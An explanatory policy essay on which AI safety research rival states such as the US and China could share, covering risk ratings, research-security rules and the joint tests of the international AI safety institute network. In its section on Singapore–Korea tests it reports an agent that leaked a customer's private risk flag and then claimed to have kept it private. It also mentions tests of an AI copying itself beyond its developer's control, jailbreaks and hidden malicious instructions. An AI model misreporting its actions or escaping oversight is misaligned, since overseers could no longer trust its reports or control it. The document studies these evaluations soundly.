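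In 2026 Casper and Mindermann made a more detailed proposal, that evaluation reports should state the system's version and environment, the exact task, the criteria for success, and how testers drew out the system's abilities. Two laboratories that follow such a protocol can compare results without exchanging models. A regulator could also rely on a foreign test instead of repeating it, which is roughly what the scientists in Venice meant when they asked states to make their safety frameworks commensurable.

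The need for comparable results may be the best argument for a shared agenda in particular. A rich state can fund its own discoveries and tolerate some duplication, but it cannot by itself make its results comparable with another country's. But laboratories that use identical methods may all miss the same problem, so testers would also need some independent methods.

### Difficulties and replies

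Blomquist and colleagues worry about free riding. A state may hold back on safety because its competitor could spend the same money on offensive AI, and companies may invest less if everyone expects them to give the results away. They call for incentives that keep private investment going while producing a common benefit, but they leave the design to later research. This answer is weak because the cost-sharing example works only if a rule makes both sides pay.

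Trust is a related difficulty. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, rejected an agreement with China to slow AI development, saying "we don't have trust and we can't verify". This objection has less force against shared research, because an American laboratory can test a method that Chinese scientists publish even if it distrusts their government. However, the laboratory cannot easily find out whether they withheld a better method.

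A shared problem can go unaddressed because no one in particular is responsible for it. Blomquist and colleagues worry that the language of global public goods takes pressure off the few companies and states that build the most powerful systems. They suggest starting with national and regional safety rules, which keep responsibility clear, and building international arrangements on top of them.

A few countries build frontier models, while most only use them and have little say in how they work. Poorer countries may see safety requirements as a brake on their development, much as they once saw limits on carbon emissions. Blomquist and colleagues do not think developing countries can rely on the promise that safe AI will eventually make every economy richer, because they could lose both the near-term benefits and any influence over the rules. They want arrangements that include training, knowledge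 transfer and a role in decisions. Training matters because free access to a test suite is of little use to a ministry if nobody there can run it.

They also suggest that countries that develop advanced AI but stand outside the main rivalries could act as "safety entrepreneurs", though they concede that the rivals themselves currently have the most advanced AI. Singapore has shown that a smaller country can at least bring the scientists together.

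Where safety work also improves capabilities, Blomquist and colleagues propose separating out what states can safely share and passing on more sensitive results through trusted intermediaries or selective disclosure. This lowers L, but states also share less, so the proposal is already narrower than the broadest version of the case.

The last difficulty is that "safety" means different things to different groups. Blomquist and colleagues compare four documents from 2024 that apply the idea of a public good to AI. The Venice scientists meant technical protection against catastrophe. Signatories of the Manhattan Declaration, a statement by 21 researchers and policy experts, meant scientific understanding. A Chinese report listed safety with reliability and fairness as part of good governance, and the UN advisory body included the capacity of poorer countries to develop AI.

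Premier Li Qiang went further at the 2025 World AI Conference in Shanghai, saying that AI itself should be an international public good, according to Concordia AI's *World AI Conference Recap*. An American official could reasonably hear that as a request for the technology that export controls are meant to withhold. Chan writes in *China is scared of AI* that Chinese policymakers currently worry more about political and social risks, including chatbots that say the wrong thing about Taiwan, than about superhuman AI. Chinese officials might count research on preventing such answers as safety work even if American officials considered it censorship.

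Blomquist and colleagues reply that no single definition captures everything and that several can be used together. They count bias, invasions of privacy and threats to human agency as safety problems. A joint fund would have to choose among these problems, but the two sides need to agree only on the projects they pay for together. A test of whether a model can help someone build a biological weapon is useful to both governments, even if they define safety differently.

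## The case for sharing only low-risk areas

In the cost-sharing example, each state lost an amount L by helping its competitor, and the bargain worked as long as L was small. Advocates of sharing only low-risk areas accept this reasoning but doubt that L is small for every kind of research. They would estimate how much a state could lose by working with a rival in each area and start where that loss is lowest.

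Bucknall and colleagues attempted a detailed estimate of this kind in April 2025, in *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* They wanted to fill a gap in the checks that governments already ask for. An academic planning a project with a partner in a rival country typically has to look the partner up on sanctions lists, ask about military links, consider whether anyone could misuse the results, and consult export control lists. Companies face rules on foreign investment. Few of these checks consider the details of a technology, so they give little help to someone choosing between, say, a joint benchmark and a joint computing cluster.

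### Four ways to lose by cooperating

The method starts with four risks, which Bucknall and colleagues draw from game-theoretic writing on why states cooperate or compete.

Safety research could advance AI capabilities everywhere. A finding may make systems both safer and more capable, or fix a fault that had kept a product off the market. A state that hoped to keep these gains to itself would rather do the work alone. If a state thinks the new capability is dangerous in anyone's hands, it has a reason not to do the research at all.

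Cooperation could also advance a rival's capabilities more than one's own. This mainly worries a state that believes it is ahead. Suppose American developers already know a useful training technique and Chinese developers do not. A joint project that uses it would not improve the world's best model, but it would narrow the gap between the two countries.

A third risk is exposing sensitive information about another strategic technology. If two states jointly studied how AI could be used to attack critical computer networks, the researchers might need detailed knowledge of those networks, which few governments would share with a rival.

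Finally, cooperation could give a partner the chance to do harm. A partner might hide a backdoor (a secret way into a system) in software that both sides use. It might also divert shared resources to a purpose the other side never agreed to.

### Four areas and their ratings

Bucknall and colleagues then apply each risk to four areas in which international cooperation has begun or has prominent advocates.

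Verification is the first area, and it covers both claims verification and system verification. Most of this work confirms what someone has already claimed, so it does little to improve AI systems, but trying to prove something about a system can reveal properties its developers did not know about. Rivals can mostly avoid this by agreeing in advance which facts they will check. The Open Skies Treaty, which lets its members fly over each other's territory with cameras of an agreed resolution, limits what observers learn in a similar way. Exposing details of chips or of a data centre's security is harder to avoid, and a partner could build in a backdoor that lets it fake compliance later.

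Protocols are written procedures and best practices. Examples include a company's safety framework, a common definition of an AI incident and a standard for protecting a model's parameters from theft. Bucknall and colleagues also count joint reviews of the evidence as protocols, such as the interim version of the International AI Safety Report. Such documents mostly record what all parties already know, and the parties can draft them without access to each other's systems.

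Infrastructure means hardware, software and organisations that support safety research from outside the AI system. The clearest example is a computing cluster, which researchers could use for large safety experiments but a partner could use to build something harmful. Connecting it to existing national facilities might also reveal how those facilities work. Bucknall and colleagues think the risk of misuse is partly offset because partners are more likely to notice a rival's progress on a shared system. They also think that general testing software, such as the British institute's Inspect or Singapore's Project Moonshot, probably reveals nothing sensitive.

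Evaluation methods are hard to share safely because they involve elicitation, which means getting a model to perform as well as it can. Researchers found that telling a language model to "think step by step" greatly improved its results on many tasks. Testers use such instructions to avoid underestimating a model, and some developers have since built this instruction into their products. A technique that a state shares for testing may therefore help its rival build better models. Evaluations of chemical, biological, nuclear or cyber capabilities also require specialist knowledge that governments guard.

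| Area | Advances capabilities everywhere | Advances a rival's capabilities more | Exposes other sensitive information | Gives a chance to do harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verification | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal/moderate | Minimal/moderate |
| Protocols | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal |
| Infrastructure | Minimal/moderate | Minimal/moderate | Moderate | Moderate |
| Evaluations | Minimal/moderate | Minimal/moderate | Moderate | Minimal/moderate |

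These ratings come from the summary table by Bucknall and colleagues, who conclude that verification and protocols are the less challenging areas. In both areas, the parties mostly handle information that they already share or have agreed to reveal. It is harder to know beforehand what a partner will gain from work on evaluations or infrastructure, because an evaluation is meant to discover something new about a model and infrastructure has many uses besides safety.

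Bucknall and colleagues rate no area above "moderate" for any risk, and they say explicitly that states need not avoid cooperating on infrastructure and evaluations. Their example of joint testing, by the American and British safety institutes, is only mildly encouraging, since the two countries are close allies.

The paper also does not rate the benefits of cooperation, though it mentions some, for instance that each side is more likely to trust a verification method it helped to build. The table shows where cooperation is likely to be least risky, which may not be where it is most worthwhile.

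### Three projects put through the four risks

The ratings cover whole areas, but a government or university usually has to decide about a single project. The judgements here come from applying the method to three such projects, which Bucknall and colleagues did not rate.

One low-risk project would be a common format for incident reports. American and Chinese experts would agree on what counts as an AI incident, how serious it must be before a company has to report it, and who receives which details. This work wouldn't make anyone's models more capable, the blank form would contain no secrets, and neither side would get access to the other's systems, so the project does well on all four risks.

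Completed incident forms are more sensitive to share than blank ones. Existing public databases rely on news articles, and Bucknall and colleagues think effective monitoring may also need data on incidents that never became public. Since a detailed account of misuse can help others repeat it, two states could reasonably adopt the same form but exchange only summaries of the incidents they record.

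A method for proving how much computing power a training run used also poses little capability risk of either kind, because learning that a run stayed under some limit doesn't teach an engineer how to train a better model. But if the proof depends on features inside the chip, the people designing the proof may need to know how the chip works. American officials would be reluctant to explain that to Chinese engineers while their government restricts chip exports to China. Some proposed methods don't depend on the chip's design and could avoid this problem.

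Such a project also gives a partner a motive to cheat, because a hidden flaw would let it under-report its training runs for years. Bucknall and colleagues suggest developing verification tools in the open and paying outsiders who find flaws. That should help with software, but less with chips, which outsiders cannot inspect as easily as published code. If the finished method involves inspectors, using it adds another security risk, because they might see a data centre's security systems while counting its processors.

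The third project, a test of whether a model helps people make biological weapons, would probably do little for AI capabilities in general. However, the testers must get the best possible performance out of the model, and a rival could apply what they learn to its own models. Bucknall and colleagues add that a numerical score for a dangerous capability could guide someone trying to build a system with that capability.

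The largest risk is that the test exposes sensitive information. Writing good tasks requires specialists who know which steps in making a weapon are difficult and what a correct answer looks like. The "moderate" rating for evaluations as a whole seems too low for this one. If each side also tested the other's unreleased models, each could abuse its access, although Bucknall and colleagues think such abuse is unlikely to go completely unnoticed.

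Rivals could still agree on how many participants such a study needs, how to choose a comparison group and how to report uncertainty, while each side wrote its own tasks. Bucknall and colleagues think research on the general science of evaluation is less likely to reveal anything about current systems. They also cite early demonstrations of secure environments where a tester can run an evaluation while keeping the test data private.

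The form of cooperation matters at least as much as the area. For example, sharing the study design for a biological test may be safer than sharing a complete set of incident reports, even though evaluations have worse ratings than protocols. The method is therefore probably more useful for designing a project than for choosing a field.

### What rivals can discuss without leaking secrets

Joint research usually begins with conversation, which can itself leak sensitive information. In *Topics for track IIs*, Guest and Williams (2024) asked what Americans and Chinese could discuss about advanced AI without doing so. Track II meetings are unofficial talks between private citizens, such as academics, rather than governments. Guest and Williams work at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank.

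They check each topic for two risks. The first is proliferation, which means spreading information about how to build AI systems with greater offensive or dual-use (both civilian and military) capabilities. The second is unintended capabilities disclosure, which means revealing how capable a country's AI systems are when its government doesn't want that known.

Disclosure is hard to avoid. If a participant mentions that her company has started testing for some dangerous ability, others may conclude that its models are close to having it. The same can happen if one delegation keeps bringing up biological weapons, or if a developer suddenly tightens its precautions. Guest and Williams mainly advise participants to stick to public information, though they admit that non-public examples would make some discussions more productive.

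Within those limits they find plenty to talk about. Participants can compare how their countries regulate AI, share lessons from putting good practices into effect, discuss red lines that developers should not cross, and consider how to keep dangerous systems away from third parties. For technical safety methods, Guest and Williams look for research that is unlikely to make AI systems more useful. They suggest three subjects:

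- work on how separate AI systems behave when they interact, because it improves the interactions more than any one system
- methods that stop a system from acquiring money or influence it doesn't need, which may even make it less capable
- anomaly detection, which warns people when a system behaves unusually and can slow it down with false alarms

People who favor sharing only low-risk areas are more hesitant to share filters against misuse. Such filters may not make a model more capable, but China requires generative AI to uphold core socialist values, so an American researcher who shares a better filter might help improve censorship there.

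Within evaluations, Guest and Williams separate tests for offensive capabilities, such as knowledge of how to make a biological weapon, from tests for evasive capabilities, which would help an AI system escape human oversight, for example by copying itself to a server that its developer doesn't control. They would share technical details only about tests for evasion. A rival could turn better offensive capabilities against the country that shared them, but it is harder to see what it would gain from a system that nobody can control. They add that a country may prefer its rival not to know how good the rival's own offensive systems are, since not knowing makes it harder to plan their use.

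This distinction is less clear now than it was in 2024. In the 2026 Singapore Consensus, Casper and Mindermann list cyberattacks, persuasion and AI research among the capabilities that could help a system undermine human control. Testing whether an AI agent can break out of a company's network also tests its ability to break into one. Guest and Williams foresaw part of the problem when they noted that methods for testing whether a model can replicate on its own might help people build better agents.

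Guest and Williams also cover the risk of revealing how good a country's AI is, which is missing from the four risks in Bucknall and colleagues. The latter include a risk of exposing sensitive information, but it concerns other strategic technologies, such as networks or weapons, and does not clearly include AI capabilities. This omission matters for incident reports, because a rival would learn a good deal about an unreleased model from a report that it had gained access to a bank's systems, even if the report contained no usable technical detail. Guest and Williams leave out espionage that participants may be exposed to by attending a meeting, as well as backdoors in shared systems, which fall outside their focus on talks, so a careful government would use both lists.

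### How far to trust the ratings

The ratings are expert judgements. Bucknall and colleagues give a reason for each one, but they do not define "minimal" or "moderate", describe a scoring procedure or test the ratings against past projects. Three anonymous reviewers commented on the paper, and it later appeared in conference proceedings, but reviewers can only judge whether the reasons are plausible. For any single risk, the ratings for verification and evaluations differ by at most half a step, and another group of experts could easily rate one of them half a step higher or lower.

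All 22 authors list institutions outside China, which is a more serious limitation for a paper about what rivals can share. Chinese officials might see the risks differently. For example, Washington could also use a reliable count of the advanced chips in Chinese data centres to tell how well its export controls were working. Beijing could reasonably consider that count very sensitive, even if the technique for obtaining it was harmless.

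Bucknall and colleagues answer some of this criticism in advance by claiming fairly little. They describe their ratings as relative, do not claim that their four risks are the only ones, and say they do not aim to settle which areas are most suitable. These caveats are a fair defence of the paper, but they are less help to anyone who cites the ratings as proof that an area is safe.

The raters also did not judge the four areas in quite the same way. They rated verification a minimal risk on capabilities partly because partners can avoid research that might reveal new properties of a system, and protocols a minimal risk on secrets partly because partners can avoid matters of national security. Partners could be just as selective about evaluations, and Bucknall and colleagues point out that tests for bias or false statements need not involve any secrets. But evaluations were rated a "moderate"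 risk for sensitive information because of the biological and cyber tests. If the raters had assumed the same selectiveness throughout, evaluations would look considerably better, and the gap between the easy and hard areas would narrow.

The categories are broad and overlap. Software for running evaluations counts as infrastructure, and Bucknall and colleagues think that sharing it probably avoids the risks of sharing evaluation methods. Standards for protecting model parameters count as protocols, although a detailed standard could reveal weaknesses in existing security. Large parts of safety research, including alignment training and interpretability, are outside the four areas and have no rating, so a laboratory cannot use the table to decide whether to work on them with a rival. Bucknall and colleagues call their overview non-comprehensive, but these omissions matter because people worry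 most often about capability externalities in research that makes models behave better.

Protocols have the best ratings, but states can bend standards to their own interests. A World Trade Organization agreement requires countries to use international standards instead of domestic ones, so that they cannot favour their own companies. Bucknall and colleagues write that, in practice, this has let Chinese actors take standards they had largely pushed through the ITU, the United Nations agency for telecommunications, and impose them on foreign companies in China. Similarly, whoever defines an AI incident could leave out the failures that are most common in their own country's products.

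They reply that such misuse by Chinese actors is more the exception than the rule, and that the most influential standards bodies still work well. They worry that politics could weaken the science in jointly written protocols, but they also see an advantage, since a protocol can turn research into an agreement that governments act on. This reply makes protocols look like a reasonable place to start, but it doesn't fully justify a rating of "minimal", because a bad standard can put one side's companies at a disadvantage for years without anyone tampering with a system.

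The method leaves out benefits, which is probably its biggest weakness if a government wants to use it to set priorities. Suppose that, after costs, a common incident format is worth 1 to each state and causes no loss from helping a competitor, while a shared biological test is worth 6 to each and causes a loss of 2. The test leaves each state with a net gain of 4, compared with 1 for the format, but a government that ranked projects by risk alone would begin with the format. That would be the right choice if the loss from the test were 6 or more.

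Bucknall and colleagues leave the study of benefits to future work. Guest and Williams also leave open how much weight to give to avoiding leaks, but they say that sharing even tests for offensive capabilities might make a country safer if its rival seemed likely to cause an accident and unlikely to use offensive AI.

### Newer criteria from 2025 and 2026

Later writers have proposed other ways to choose, and some of them lead to different answers.

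One criterion is the technology's complexity. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) summarises a study by the political scientist Jeffrey Ding of American cooperation on nuclear safety with the Soviet Union, Russia and China. Ding found that more complex safety technologies need close technical cooperation and a lot of trust, because each side risks exposing sensitive information. Bucknall and colleagues cite the same study on an early nuclear lock that was simple enough to explain without giving away weapons secrets.

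By this standard, an incident format is easy to share, but a proof of computing power is harder to share than its area's rating suggests. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) identifies more than 20 verification mechanisms and describes implementing them securely, from the chips up, as a major challenge. A rival would have to understand much of how these mechanisms work before trusting them.

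Another criterion is whether a technology becomes more valuable when others adopt it. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025) argues that verification technology favours collaboration because every country gains if all use the same standard. This is plausible for claims verification, since a proof is worthless unless the other side accepts it. But the work that the paper proposes to pool comes from three allies, Britain, the United States and France, and the French example, CompCert, concerns proving software correct. The paper's example of cooperation between adversaries is the Cold War experiment on monitoring nuclear tests. This leaves little evidence that rivals would share methods of system verification.

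The 2026 Singapore Consensus, with its test of minimal downside risk, is more favorable to evaluations. Casper and Mindermann cite Bucknall and colleagues when they count risk evaluations among the areas of mutual interest, although that paper rated evaluations among the harder areas. The two positions would be compatible if the 2026 edition meant only selected evaluations, but it includes those of dangerous capabilities, which Bucknall and colleagues found most sensitive. The disagreement is odd because Mindermann and Bengio co-wrote the earlier paper and Bucknall contributed to the 2026 edition.

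Policy writers give more weight to political feasibility. ChinaTalk's *How Trump and Xi Can Do AI Safety* recommends starting with the most tractable subjects, perhaps with a working group on one or two of them, partly because unofficial dialogues between experts have already identified many risks that the two governments could discuss. Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* recommends that they regularly exchange information, plans and research on assessing and reducing the risks of AI models. Neither side would have to make concessions in return, and talks about regulation or export controls would proceed separately.

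The Brookings proposal would begin with risk assessment, the area where Bucknall and colleagues would be most careful. Politically, it helps that officials could start before settling the dispute over chips. They would still have to decide how much detail about each test to include in the documents they exchange.

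## The case for keeping safety research among allies

Some people would keep unpublished safety research among allies because they doubt that officials can reliably identify projects in which a state loses little by helping its rival. In terms of the cost-sharing example, they think L is usually large or can't be known until the rival already has the research.

This view has support in Washington, though its supporters mostly write about AI in general and say little about safety research. In January 2025 Senator Josh Hawley introduced a bill that would bar American companies from doing AI research in China or with Chinese companies. Dario Amodei, who heads the AI developer Anthropic, argued in *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024) that a coalition of democracies should seek a clear lead in powerful AI, partly by keeping chips from its adversaries. His argument is about chips, and it supports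 withholding safety research only if publishing that research would also shrink the lead. Anthropic itself publishes a good deal of safety research.

The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the successor to the US AI safety institute, works with foreign institutes on evaluation methods. NIST's *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* (2026) says that CAISI does so to promote practices that "reflect American values, and counter authoritarian influence". That aim gives CAISI an obvious reason not to work with China.

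### Arguments for withholding, and the replies

Armed forces are reluctant to field a weapon that may ignore orders or fail unpredictably. Research that makes a model follow instructions reliably could therefore remove a rival military's best reason not to deploy it. Bucknall and colleagues likewise warn that safety advances could make a system more suitable for deployment. This is probably the most serious argument for withholding safety research from rivals, because it applies even when the research works as intended.

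Supporters of sharing reply that a rival under pressure may field an unreliable system anyway, and its failures would then threaten everyone. The United States accepted similar reasoning in the early 1960s, when it explained the basic design of its nuclear locks to the Soviet Union. But the Soviet Union already had nuclear weapons, and the locks only made them safer to keep. If a military is still deciding whether to trust an AI system, a better safety method could lead it to deploy the system.

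Exchanges also expose people and methods. *CCP on the Quad* (2024), a report from two committees of the US House of Representatives, counted almost 9,000 papers with Chinese co-authors that American military or intelligence agencies had helped fund. Anyone can read a published paper, so the committees worried more about the expertise that scientists pass on while they work together. For instance, a co-author learns which approaches failed, which papers often leave out.

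However, expertise moves in both directions. Microsoft opened a research laboratory in China in 1998, and Bucknall and colleagues write that such American ventures significantly boosted the Chinese technology industry. In 2015 a team there introduced deep residual networks, a design that greatly advanced AI research worldwide. Neither this example nor the number of joint papers shows which country gained more.

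David Sacks's objection that nobody can check a rival's promises also applies to some research. A Chinese laboratory could promise to use a method only in civilian products, and its American partners would have no way to find out if it broke its word. Nobody has a good reply yet for cases where safety depends on how the other side uses a method as well as on whether the method works.

Finally, talks may give a rival time to catch up if the leading country slows its AI development during negotiations and the rival does not. This is a reasonable worry about a proposed pause in AI development. It applies much less to a research exchange, because neither side has to stop training models to compare test methods. It does apply, however, if a government delays new export controls to keep its partner in the talks.

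### Similar concerns in China

Chinese researchers also have legal reasons to say little. In 2023 China extended its counter-espionage law beyond state secrets to other documents and data related to national security and interests, without defining those interests precisely. In 2024 it revised its state secrets law to cover "work secrets", information that is not a state secret but could cause harm if leaked. If a foreign colleague asks about a model's dangerous capabilities, a Chinese scientist may not know whether it is legal to answer. In early 2025 the Wall Street Journal reported that Chinese authorities had advised leading AI researchers to avoid travel to the United States, partly because they might reveal confidential information.

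The suspicion that Western talk of AI safety is meant to contain China also has some basis. The Global Times editorial called AI risk a pretext for chip controls, and NIST's phrase about authoritarian influence would do little to dispel that view. NIST says it will "advocate for U.S. interests" in the discussions, so a Chinese official could reasonably conclude that CAISI wants evaluation standards to serve those interests.

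Each government's precautions give the other a reason to take its own. The precautions may still be rational, but because a country may refuse to share in response to its rival's precautions, its refusal is poor evidence of what it is hiding.

### Research-security rules

American research-security rules already put part of this view into practice. They mostly restrict people, institutions and unpublished knowledge, and place few limits on published research.

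| Rule | What it restricts | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Export controls on technology | Passing controlled technical knowledge to foreigners without a required licence, even inside the United States | Published research, and basic or applied research that its authors intend to publish |
| US–China science agreement, renewed in December 2024 | Official cooperation under the agreement, which now covers only basic research and excludes critical and emerging technologies such as AI | Work between universities or companies, which the agreement does not govern |
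| Funding rules in the CHIPS and Science Act of 2022 | Federal research money for members of foreign talent programmes that the law calls "malign" | Ordinary co-authorship, conference talks and open publication |
| Presidential Proclamation 10043 of 2020 | Student and exchange visas for Chinese graduate students and researchers with ties to institutions that support China's "military-civil fusion" | Undergraduate study, remote collaboration and published work |

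American export controls restrict private sharing of safety research more than publication. An American company may post a new alignment method online, where the Chinese army can read it. Before publication, it would probably need a licence to explain the method to an engineer at Huawei, because the Commerce Department restricts almost all exports of American technology to Huawei. This distinction makes sense if publication is a deliberate choice and private help is more dangerous. It also means that the easiest way for two laboratories to cooperate is to publish their results.

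The United States went further with a January 2025 rule that put the parameters of the most powerful closed models under export control but exempted open-weight models. In May 2025, the Trump administration announced that it would withdraw the rule.

A dispute in March 2026 showed how easily such rules can spread beyond what the law requires. NeurIPS, a major machine-learning conference, linked to an American sanctions search tool in its author handbook. The change effectively banned submissions from Huawei and the chipmaker SMIC, according to The Standard's *China boycotts top AI conference after ban on papers*. Caixin Global's *Top AI Conference Tightens Sanctions Compliance, Snaring Chinese Tech Giants* (2026) reported that senior researchers resigned from their conference roles and that China's computer federation urged members to disengage unless the rule changed. The China Association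 for Science and Technology announced a boycott. It accused the organisers of bringing "political hegemony into academic exchanges" (Tang, 2026, *China Science Body Condemns NeurIPS Over Alleged Politicization*).

The organisers apologised, blaming a misunderstanding with the conference's lawyers, and said the tool covered many more restrictions than the conference had to follow (NeurIPS, *The Fortieth Annual Conference on Neural Information Processing Systems*, 2026). The new link leads to the Treasury's list of sanctioned people and companies, according to The Transmitter's *Neuroscience conference policy draws confusion, apology*. NeurIPS says all "compliant" institutions may submit, so some exclusions remain.

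Caixin Global described the original ban as covering the Specially Designated Nationals list, which prohibits nearly all dealings with those on it. Huawei and SMIC had been on a different Treasury list since 2021, one that stops Americans from trading in their securities. The search tool covers both lists, which probably explains the confusion. The original rule also applied regardless of a paper's subject, so a Huawei paper on detecting dangerous model behaviour would have been treated the same as one on faster training.

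### The network of AI safety institutes

Governments that want to work on safety without China can already do so through the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, which began in November 2024 with Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States. All ten were still members in July 2026, and China was not among them. "Allies" is a slightly loose description, since Singapore has no defence treaty with the United States. Singapore also hosts the conferences behind the Singapore Consensus, where it works with Chinese scientists.

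The network dropped "safety institutes" from its name in December 2025 and became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, which Britain coordinates. The UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* presents the change as a closer focus on the science of testing. Britain and the United States had already dropped "Safety" from the names of their own institutes, which became the AI Security Institute and CAISI. The new name describes the network's work fairly well, because its joint projects have mostly been about how to test.

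Some members share more than test methods. Canada and Britain agreed to exchange staff and computing resources. The *Joint ministerial statement between Canada and the UK*, published by Canada's industry ministry, ISED, says that the British institute would share its priority access to a national computing facility for joint research. In July 2025 the two institutes also signed a $1 million partnership to fund alignment research, according to the Government of Canada's *Question Period Note*. Bucknall and colleagues rated shared infrastructure among the harder areas for rivals to cooperate on, so being allies makes a real difference here.

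Allies also get access to unreleased models. In late 2024 the American and British AI safety institutes jointly tested Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 before their release, including for biological and cyber capabilities. Either company would be very unlikely to give a Chinese government body the same access.

### What the joint tests found

The network has run three joint tests, and Singapore and South Korea have added their own.

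| Date of results | Institutes | Models | Tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2024 | United States, United Kingdom and Singapore | Llama 3.1 405B | School mathematics, reading comprehension and a multilingual benchmark in 14 languages |
| February 2025 | Network members, led by Singapore, Japan and the United Kingdom | Mistral Large and Gemma 2 | Harmful requests in ten languages, and cybersecurity tasks |
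| July 2025 | Eight countries' institutes and the European Commission, led by Singapore and the United Kingdom | Anonymous; two agents in each half of the test | Fraud and data leakage in nine languages, and cybersecurity tasks |
| January and June 2026 | Singapore and South Korea | Three anonymous agents each time | Office, customer-service and personal tasks that involve private data |

The pilot used deliberately easy tests. Singapore AISI's *A Pilot Testing Exercise from the International Network of AI Safety Institutes* (2024) says that models had probably already mastered the mathematics and reading tests, and that the institutes wanted to learn how to test together. On mathematics, the same model scored 89.9% in Singapore, 94.8% in Britain and 96.4% in America. The three teams exchanged code and output logs and found that the scores differed because of how they extracted the answers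 and how much they let the model write. Singapore's corrected score was 96.2%.

Debugging could not remove the gap between the teams' scores on the reading test. The American team scored 82.7, Singapore 77.5 and Britain 73.3, mainly because the Americans had asked the model to reason step by step and had spent more time improving their instructions. Allies can learn from this, but officials worry about giving this kind of elicitation skill away to rivals, and comparing logs would reveal it.

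The second test measured whether safeguards hold in other languages. Institutes gave two open-weight models prompts about privacy, crime, intellectual property and jailbreaks (attempts to trick a model out of its safeguards), and native speakers checked the automatic grades. Vij, Chua and colleagues (2026) found in *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* that safety in other languages was usually slightly worse than in English, but within about 10 to 15%. The models were weakest against jailbreaks. In some languages, including Mandarin, they sometimes gave a warning and then part of the harmful instructions. The results come from a single run with few reviewers per language, so small differences between languages mean little.

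The cybersecurity half of that test used a public set of hacking tasks and an internal benchmark from France. Britain ran 130,000 attempts on the French benchmark alone. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving Methodologies for AI Model Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2025) describes the setup but gives no scores.

In the third test, the models acted as agents with simulated tools. One task might ask an agent to post tweets from a file, one of which contained a password. Others asked the agent outright to commit fraud, or hid a malicious instruction in a web page. *Advancing Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reports average pass rates of about 46% for one agent and 23% for the other, far below those in the earlier conversational test. Pass rates were slightly higher in English overall, but the pattern varied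 by model and risk.

Those pass rates make the agents look less safe than they were, since many of the fails were on harmless tasks that agents failed because they could not use a tool. The grading was also unreliable, as two AI judges disagreed with human reviewers on about 23% and 28% of cases on average and were usually more lenient.

Britain, Australia and the EU's AI Office ran the cybersecurity tasks. UK AISI's *International joint testing exercise* reports that doubling the amount of text an agent could process, from 2.5 to 5 million tokens (words or parts of words), produced almost no extra successes. Faults in the test environment affected 13 to 40% of the tasks the agents failed, so the scores may understate their abilities. The United States is not listed as a participant, although the network still counted it as a member.

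### Singapore and South Korea

The Singapore and Korean institutes tested whether agents leak private data during ordinary work, when nobody is attacking them. In the first round, each institute ran 11 scenarios ten times with each of three agents. Singapore AISI's *Testing AI Agents for Data Leakage Risks in Realistic Tasks* (2026) reports that 39% of the best agent's runs were both fully correct and fully safe in Singapore's set-up, but only 8% were in Korea's. For the weakest agent, the figures were 2% and 0%.

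The June report used 12 scenarios and different agents, so its results can't be compared with January's to measure progress. *An Evaluation of Data Leakage Risks in Tool-Using LLM Agents* (Baek, Noh and colleagues, 2026) again scored correctness and safety separately. In one of the Korean scenarios, all three agents met at least 97% of the criteria for correctness, but only 10% of runs were fully safe. Another agent was handling a refund for a customer whom the company's records marked as a risk. It noted that it must not reveal this, told the customer anyway, and then claimed to have kept it private.

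The institutes agreed on the scenarios, the scoring criteria and the AI judge, but built their testing systems independently. On the six Singaporean scenarios, the best agent was fully correct and safe in 58% of runs in Singapore's tests and 35% in Korea's. If two friendly institutes get such different results after months of joint work, rivals who exchanged only their final scores would learn very little. This is a problem for proposals to share results while keeping methods private.

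### What the institutes shared and kept private

The institutes made much of their material public. The multilingual prompts from the second test are in an open online repository, and Singapore published its own tasks and testing system from the January exercise. A laboratory in Shanghai can use both. The three institutes exchanged code and logs in the pilot, but the later reports usually don't show which model received which score. In the second test, readers know the names of the two models but not which was safer.

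None of the network's three tests involved biological or chemical weapons, so they provide little evidence of how far allies would share the most sensitive evaluations. The network has not settled what to share and what to withhold. UK AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations* listed this as an open question in February 2026.

Canada's institute offered an answer that July. UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) summarises it as a case for openness about an evaluation's purpose and method, with exceptions for data on weapons and cyberattacks and for details of successful jailbreaks. ISED's *What information should AI evaluators share?* calls this "selective disclosure" and applies it to everyone, regardless of country.

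Trust is limited even inside the network. Thurnherr (2025), in *Which Information should the UK and US AISI share*, argues that the two institutes should share some kinds of information with the other members, withhold others and decide on the rest case by case. She gives Britain and the United States special attention because both have frontier AI companies. Separating allies from rivals would therefore not be enough to determine what an American tester should send to Kenya.

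China's exclusion therefore limits its access to the network's discussions and unpublished logs more than its access to the methods. The network also loses a source of information about how Chinese developers test their own models. It has tested safeguards in Mandarin twice without a Chinese institute, and in the second test Australia ran the independent check of the Mandarin results. Mandarin speakers in other countries can judge whether an answer is harmful, but they cannot provide that information.

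## The case that research priorities are not the bottleneck

The arguments about sharing all assume that it matters which research topics scientists from rival states agree on. A sceptic can accept that they agreed on a list in Singapore but doubt that it makes anyone safer. The scientists may have agreed easily because the list ruled out so little, and companies may already be ignoring safety methods that researchers worked out years ago. Few people have published these objections to the Singapore Consensus itself, but some of the most damaging admissions come from its own writers.

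### A list that leaves little out

In *Expert Survey*, O'Brien, Dolan and colleagues (2025) criticised several high-quality overviews of the field, including the 2025 edition by name, for not ranking their topics. Without a ranking, they argued, funders may favour the most visible laboratories and fashionable approaches, crowding out lesser-known work that could achieve more. This is a fair point, although they were also making the case for their own survey.

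Some people close to the Consensus seem to have noticed the same gap. *Singapore Consensus on AI Safety Priorities*, an invitation by Concordia AI, Safe AI Forum and the Singapore AI Safety Hub to a follow-up workshop, asked which safety priorities matter most, a question that a list of priorities should already have answered.

### What 53 experts ranked

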